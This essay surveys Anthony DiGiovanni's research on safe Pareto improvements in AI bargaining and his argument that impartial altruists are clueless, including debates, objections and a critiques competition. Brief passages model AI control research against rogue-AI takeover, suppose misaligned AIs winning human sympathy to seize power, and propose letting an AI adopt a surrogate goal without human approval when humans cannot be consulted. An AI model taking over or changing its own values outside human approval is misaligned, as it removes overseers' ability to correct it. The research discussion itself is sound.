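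This assumes that players can transfer value without loss and that the outsider can't influence their choices. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested other token games on random two-player games, 50,000 of each size from three to nine moves per player. When players could pay each other, SPIs existed much more often and brought larger gains than under earlier methods. Payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, since they can shift gains from one player to the other. Real conflicts don't have random payoffs, so these tests don't estimate how often SPIs would be available in practice.

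### The justification gap

Even if an SPI is better than the default, it may not be the best option. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for SPIs. His framework with Conitzer compares having people's delegates play the original game with having them play a modified one. Everyone prefers the modified game, but someone might do even better by giving their delegate different instructions. For example, if Bob expects Alice to back down, he may prefer telling his agent never to give in to threats over giving it a surrogate goal.

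DiGiovanni and colleagues try to address the gap by not singling out any default. If Bob prefers a program that never gives in, he can use it as the default inside a renegotiation program, and the argument for renegotiating applies again. This answer depends on the assumption about punishment. Oesterheld has discussed another answer, in which an agent separates the decisions by adopting the surrogate goal before considering other commitments.

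### Demands made in the expectation of an SPI

An agent that expects an SPI to make any conflict less harmful may demand more, much as insurance can make people careless. Its rivals may foresee this and refuse to take part. DiGiovanni considers two conditions they might impose.

Participation independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if its counterpart hadn't taken part in the SPI. Foreknowledge independence requires it to make the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the counterpart wouldn't take part.

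An agent that demands 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part in the SPI satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence if it chose 60% because it expected an SPI to limit the damage, and would have demanded only 50% had it known that its counterpart would refuse. If the counterpart does refuse and demands 50%, the two end up in conflict. They would have reached a deal if the agent hadn't expected an SPI.

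Participation independence has a clear rationale, which is that taking part shouldn't weaken a counterpart's bargaining position. Renegotiation programs satisfy it automatically in the model of simultaneous commitment. DiGiovanni finds the exact argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, although that property would keep an SPI from causing conflict with agents that don't use one.

If foreknowledge independence is necessary, it matters whether an AI acquires a surrogate goal before or after its demands are set. An AI that already has the surrogate goal will care about the threats its demands provoke. An agent that sets the demands first, knowing that threats will later target a surrogate goal instead, has nothing at stake and may demand too much.

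### Keeping SPIs available

DiGiovanni thinks that AIs advanced enough to cause a catastrophe will probably use SPIs without any help. The agenda he published in April 2026 addresses the risk that early AIs or their developers will accidentally leave later systems unable to use SPIs or without an incentive to use them.

For example, a developer worried about misalignment might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developer could have allowed an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. DiGiovanni thinks this would add little risk of misalignment, though it would require the AI to judge correctly when the exception applies.

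DiGiovanni plans to test whether current models make mistakes that could lock out SPIs. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment without considering alternatives, misunderstand what an SPI is, or make a high-stakes decision without looking into SPIs despite having time and a clear reason to. The tests would begin with chat conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents in more realistic settings. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and he is unsure how much findings about today's models will apply to later ones.

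He also plans a pitch asking technical staff at AI companies to keep SPIs available where this takes little effort, for example by including good material on SPIs in training data. The pitch would cover examples of model failures and historical precedents such as single combat.

He hopes AI research assistants will largely handle other questions, such as how an AI's views on decision theory would affect its willingness to use SPIs. In April 2026 he reported that models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even with a lot of context. He plans a benchmark to show which tasks researchers can safely delegate. Conceptual arguments are hard to check quickly, so researchers could easily miss a persuasive mistake.

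Much of this work has only begun. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions an unfinished benchmark and a brief report on initial tests of models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs. In *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026), DiGiovanni describes a workflow for further tests and roughly what he counts as an unambiguous failure. According to the update, "very limited capacity" was holding the work back, and CLR planned a four-week course for August 2026 to train possible recruits.

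## The argument that impartial altruists are clueless

An impartial altruist wants to do whatever is best for everyone, however distant they are in space or time. DiGiovanni argues that nobody can currently tell which actions are best in this sense. He made the case in four posts in 2025 and restated it as three premises in *Cluelessness* (2026).

DiGiovanni starts from unawareness, which means failing to conceive of some possible outcomes, or conceiving of them too coarsely to evaluate them. Some futures fit no description anyone has thought of. Others fit only a coarse one, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers futures where the AI turns everything within reach into paperclips, futures where it leaves 1% to humans, and countless others.

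Under ordinary uncertainty, a gambler doesn't know how a die will land, but can list the six results and say what each is worth. The die could stop in countless positions on the table, but the gambler doesn't care which. An impartial altruist cares about every detail that affects anyone's welfare, and can't list the outcomes at that level of detail.

### Three premises

The first premise is normative. To justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, you need some reason to expect that an idealized version of yourself would assign A the higher expected value. This idealized self has the same evidence as you but can consider every possible outcome in full. You don't have to know what it would conclude, or calculate any expected values yourself.

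The second premise, which is conceptual, is that if your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no grounds for expecting your idealized self to rank A above B, below B or equal to B. DiGiovanni therefore rejects both precise expected values and the weaker requirement that you always have a best guess about which action is better.

The third premise, which is mostly empirical, is that our understanding of any two actions' total consequences really is that coarse. It follows that nobody can justifiably prefer any action to any other on impartial altruistic grounds.

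DiGiovanni models this kind of understanding with an imprecise expected value, which is a range of expected values, each calculated from a different probability distribution over outcomes. He uses a range when no single figure is better supported than many others. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), he counts option A as better than option B only if A has the higher expected value under every admissible distribution. He has no complete test for which distributions are admissible. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA*, he advises setting probabilities in the usual way but keeping all the distributions wherever the choice among many seems arbitrary.

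Suppose the expected value of action A minus that of action B ranges from −3 to +5 across the admissible distributions. A is better under some distributions and worse under others, so neither action is better overall. If A's value increases by 1, the difference ranges from −2 to +6, and neither action is better even then. If the two actions had been equally good, the increase would have made A better.

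DiGiovanni's *Resource guide* (2025) lists the objection that the ends of such a range seem as arbitrary as a single figure. He agrees that the exact numbers are arbitrary, but calls the model the least bad way to formalize a vague state of mind.

Honesty and compassion can still give us reasons to act, even if total consequences can't, so his conclusion doesn't mean that nothing matters. It doesn't favor inaction either, because doing nothing also has total consequences that we can't evaluate.

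### A model of AI safety work

The third post in the sequence applies this reasoning to AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if their goals are bad. DiGiovanni supposes that control research matters mainly because it changes the probabilities of a few persistent states of the world. In these states, space settlement begins under rogue AIs that have disempowered humans, under relatively benevolent humans, or under relatively malevolent humans. A fourth category covers everything else, including a war that prevents settlement. He scales the values so that a future under rogue AIs is worth between 0 and 1.

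| Future | Change in probability from control research, in percentage points | Value of that future |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue AIs | −2 to +1 | 0 to 1 |
| Benevolent humans | −0.5 to +1 | 0.2 to 2 |
| Malevolent humans | whatever makes the changes sum to zero | −0.5 to 0.1 |
| Everything else | −2.1 to +2.6 | −0.2 to 1.5 |

The net effect is the sum of each future's change in probability multiplied by its value. Suppose control research makes rogue AI (worth 0.7) 2 percentage points less likely, benevolent humans (worth 2) 1 point more likely, malevolent humans (worth −0.2) 0.1 points more likely and everything else (worth 0) 0.9 points more likely. The net effect is then +0.0058, so the research does good. But if the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because its rulers reflect less on ethics than the AIs would have, the net effect is −0.0122.

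The research could also do more harm than good in other ways. It might make rogue AI more likely by making companies complacent. Or it might prevent an AI takeover but mostly make other bad outcomes more likely, such as a great-power war.

DiGiovanni says that he pulled the figures "out of thin air", because his point is that we have no grounds for more precise ones. The model therefore shows only that the sign is unsettled if the ranges are this wide, not that they should be. He also treats the values of the different futures as independent, so he can combine a fairly good future under rogue AIs with a poor one under benevolent humans. Someone who thinks these values rise and fall together would get a narrower range.

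MacAskill and his fellow philosopher Hilary Greaves don't think any reasonable set of distributions includes one on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how often such work could backfire. Suppose you favor campaigning for the welfare of digital minds, and then learn that the campaign might help misaligned AIs win human sympathy and take power. You should perhaps also become more worried about dangers nobody has discovered yet, but it is unclear how much more. That depends on how people notice some possibilities and miss others. They may notice the ones that interest them, that their friends discuss, or that make action look worthwhile.

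Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve the problem. The number of categories grows exponentially with the number of features considered, and each category still contains good and bad cases in unknown proportions.

### Objections to the premises

David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen argued in 2020 that we can compare actions with heuristics instead of expected values. DiGiovanni replies that a heuristic can justify an impartial preference only if we have reason to think it tracks total consequences. Toby Crisford's *A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026) defends the heuristic of trusting simple, robust arguments over complex, fragile ones. But DiGiovanni thinks this amounts to neglecting complex effects, which he expects to matter a great deal in total.

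A case from the philosopher Caspar Hare also challenges the first premise. Suppose you can't rank two prizes. Someone tosses a coin to decide which prize goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the left box. You should surely take the left box, since it offers the same chances plus a dollar. Yet you know that if you looked inside, you would have no preference, because a dollar isn't enough to decide between those prizes. So you can have good reason to prefer an option even when you know you wouldn't prefer it if you were better informed.

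DiGiovanni replies that someone who looks inside the boxes has new evidence and so faces a different decision, whereas the idealized self in his argument has the same evidence as you but reasons about it better. He isn't confident in this reply. He adds that the argument doesn't need the idealized self, because even without it, impartial altruists should try to account for outcomes they haven't conceived of.

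Gregory Lewis objects to the second premise, arguing that our guesses about which actions are better need only beat chance, as good forecasters' guesses about geopolitics do. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that guesses about total consequences tend to be right. Forecasters' success is weak evidence that they are, but we have to weigh it against the biases in which possibilities occur to us, and he sees no principled way to do that. A hunch about how to weigh them would be more evidence with the same problem. His answer depends heavily on how far forecasting skill carries over to the distant future, which nobody can test directly. DiGiovanni feels "relatively confused" about the first premise and this part of the second, and expects criticism of them to be the most productive.

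MacAskill replies to the third premise that any action has unforeseeable effects, such as changing who is born centuries from now, but the chance of harm cancels out against the chance of extra good. Symmetry can justify a precise figure, as DiGiovanni agrees. If an urn holds one coin biased towards tails for every coin equally biased towards heads, a coin drawn at random has an even chance of landing heads. But he thinks we have hints about the unknown effects that point in different directions, and no way to add them up. A commenter, Robi Rahman, suggested that such hints should just lead us to a better estimate. DiGiovanni replied that an update in an ambiguous direction is different from no update. His reply is a good answer to the claim that unknown effects cancel exactly. But the hints might support only a narrow range of estimates around zero, in which case an action with large foreseeable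 benefits could still be better.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that we lack precise models in ordinary life too, and presumably aren't clueless there. DiGiovanni replies that we are clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing details. Someone treating a headache understands roughly how the pill works, or has often seen it work. Neither is true of attempts to improve the whole future. This defense of everyday decisions applies only when their goal is local. If we judge actions by their total consequences, he thinks we are probably clueless about how any two compare, including mundane ones.

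He doesn't think our cluelessness has to be permanent. With enough information and good enough models of the cosmos, we could compare some actions. Advanced AI might give us both, unless the facts that matter, such as what happens in worlds causally disconnected from ours, are impossible to learn.

### Were past reversals really unforeseen?

DiGiovanni also supports the third premise with the history of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Its members have repeatedly discovered considerations that made a seemingly good plan look bad, so he infers that there are probably more to discover.

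When Ben West asked for the clearest example in the July 2026 *AMA*, DiGiovanni suggested the campaign to eat less beef. It seemed clearly good for animals until people considered that diners might switch to chicken, which would mean many more animals suffering for the same amount of meat. He also thinks early campaigners against AI risk believed their work was robustly good, before others worried that it had drawn attention to the technology and sped it up.

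West replied that people had known about both problems for years. He thought he had read about the switch to smaller animals in a 2007 post by Brian Tomasik. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "attention hazard" in 2011, and in 2015 someone told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organization, was doing net harm for this reason. West thought altruists had misjudged risks they already knew about, and that their more recent discussions had mostly refined old ideas.

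DiGiovanni answered on July 11 that people had been only coarsely aware of these risks, and had given them too little weight because they hadn't pictured the specific ways the harm would happen. That is plausible, but it makes his claim much harder to test, since almost any misjudged risk could be said not to have been pictured in enough detail. He would need some independent way to tell coarse awareness from ordinary error.

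Another participant, Mal Graham, thought the movement was too young to be a good place to look for reversals, and gave the example of people who developed gunpowder while seeking eternal life and could hardly have foreseen modern warfare. West found historical examples of this kind less compelling than they first appear, partly because research on historical persistence tends to find weaker effects than people imagine. He accepted that a lack of past reversals wouldn't rule out future ones.

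### The critiques competition

In June 2026, Tremlett and Aldred (2026, *Announcing*) invited critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Besides the ordinary prizes, they offered up to $50,000 for an original solution to cluelessness or a critique decisive enough to move the debate. In August, Aldred and Tremlett (2026, *Results*) reported that the competition had drawn 76 essays. The judges, Mogensen, Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni, saw some promise in the winning essays but said these had not significantly changed their minds. They did not award the large prize, which remains open.

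DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own argument, and Clifton had worked with him on related ideas, so the judges' verdict is only weak evidence that the argument holds up. Mogensen had written about cluelessness but had no part in the sequence.

Elliott Thornley won first place with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. He argues that we can sometimes rule out an action that isn't best under any admissible distribution. As an invented example, suppose there are two extreme distributions. Action A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, B is worth 0 and 10, and C is worth 4 under both. Neither A nor B is better than C under both distributions, but tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both, so the coin toss is better than C. If we can identify real cases like this, some impartial preferences are justified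 and DiGiovanni's conclusion is false.

Clifton called this "a really neat argument" but doubted that we can identify such actions in practice, or that we must prefer randomizing. Thornley would also have us choose an action that is uniquely best under at least one distribution, but Clifton considers this very weak support for an action. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution and terrible under another. DiGiovanni accepts that he wouldn't be clueless in one of Thornley's hypothetical cases, but he can't think of a real case like it.

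Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* shared second place in the contest. He objects that a single probability distribution that ranks two actions differently from the rest can turn a clear preference into none, and he proposes that we prefer actions by degrees instead. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. If A's value runs from 0 to 6 and B's from 1 to 3, the midpoints are 3 and 2 and the half-widths are 3 and 1, so A scores 0.25 against B. Adding 1 to A's value raises the score to 0.5. If the two values can vary independently, A is not better than B in either case under DiGiovanni's rule.

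Whether to prefer A looks like a yes-or-no question, and Mogensen was unsure how to understand an answer that comes in degrees. Clifton thought the ends of our ranges are too fuzzy to give even a degree of preference. DiGiovanni has the same worry, and doesn't see why the possible gains should be judged larger or smaller than the possible losses.

The other second-place essay was *Bottom-up bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially. It develops an idea from *Bracketing cluelessness* (Clifton, 2025). Bracketing means basing a decision only on the consequences you aren't clueless about. In the bottom-up version, you consider each person separately, set aside everyone for whom you can't tell which action is better, and weigh up the effects on the rest. If a donation clearly helps one child and you are clueless about its effect on everyone else, you should donate.

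DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards the bottom-up version, although he finds moments of a person's life a more plausible unit than whole persons. Mogensen wasn't convinced that the essay's principles imply the verdict it claims, because that seems to depend on how we identify people across different possible futures. DiGiovanni also doubts that the method can guide action. A donation to prevent malaria seems to benefit some far-future people and harm others, and we are clueless about how those effects balance.

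### What can still guide action

If total consequences can't guide us, it may seem that we can't even object to kicking a puppy. Someone who works on AI safety might see the cruelty, work harder out of outrage, and help prevent human extinction. DiGiovanni thinks other moral views should settle the matter, but they are hard to combine with a clueless view. If you take a weighted average and give the clueless view substantial weight, its enormous range of values swamps the other views.

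His solution, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (October 2025), is to apply bracketing to moral views instead of consequences. He looks for the largest combinations of views that together still favor one of two actions. If all these combinations favor the same action, that action wins. In the puppy case, the clueless view drops out, and the remaining views, such as following your conscience, forbid the kick. The method can still account for how much is at stake under each remaining view.

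The result can depend on how one counts views. DiGiovanni gives the example of an engineer who must choose between leaking a safety flaw and reporting it internally. Both actions are permissible if she treats virtue ethics as one view and a slightly partial consequentialism as another, but only one action is permissible if she splits each view into two. He leaves open how serious this problem is in general, but argues that obviously immoral actions remain forbidden however one divides the views.

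DiGiovanni finds it plausible that his method favors work on near-term problems, using the kind of bracketing that sets aside far-future consequences. Longtermists may reply that the stakes on their view are far higher. He thinks their enormous figures rest on weaker reasons, so we can't simply compare them with near-term benefits on the same scale. Even so, he thinks that if a friend on a safety team at an AI company urgently needed advice, the method would require giving whatever advice longtermist views recommend.

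He doesn't put great weight on bracketing either. A verdict reached by ignoring most consequences feels less compelling to him than one based on all of them, although it does feel weighty when he considers whether to spare a loved one pointless pain.

### His work on s-risks

Other people at CLR have faced the same problem. Clifton, Cook and Taylor (2025), in *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, announced that Clifton was stepping down as executive director because he had become convinced that we are clueless about whether interventions against s-risks reduce expected suffering. Clifton wrote that DiGiovanni and the two other members of CLR's conceptual research team had come to a similar view, but that the other staff and the board had not. He moved partly into funding animal welfare work, though he wasn't confident that this avoided the same problem. CLR continued its work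 on s-risks, and its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) described research into which interventions reduce them, since many intuitive ones backfire.

DiGiovanni has written that we should consider ourselves clueless about interventions on AI risk. Yet in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), he writes that making these bargaining methods more likely "seems promising overall". He does not appear to have explained publicly how he reconciles these claims. He may mean only that the work is promising for preventing conflict between AI systems, leaving aside its other effects. Continuing the work is also consistent with his argument, which gives him no impartial reason to prefer anything else.

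DiGiovanni argues that people who work on AI risk only because nobody has offered a better idea should admit this, since they will then be more open to a better idea if one comes along.
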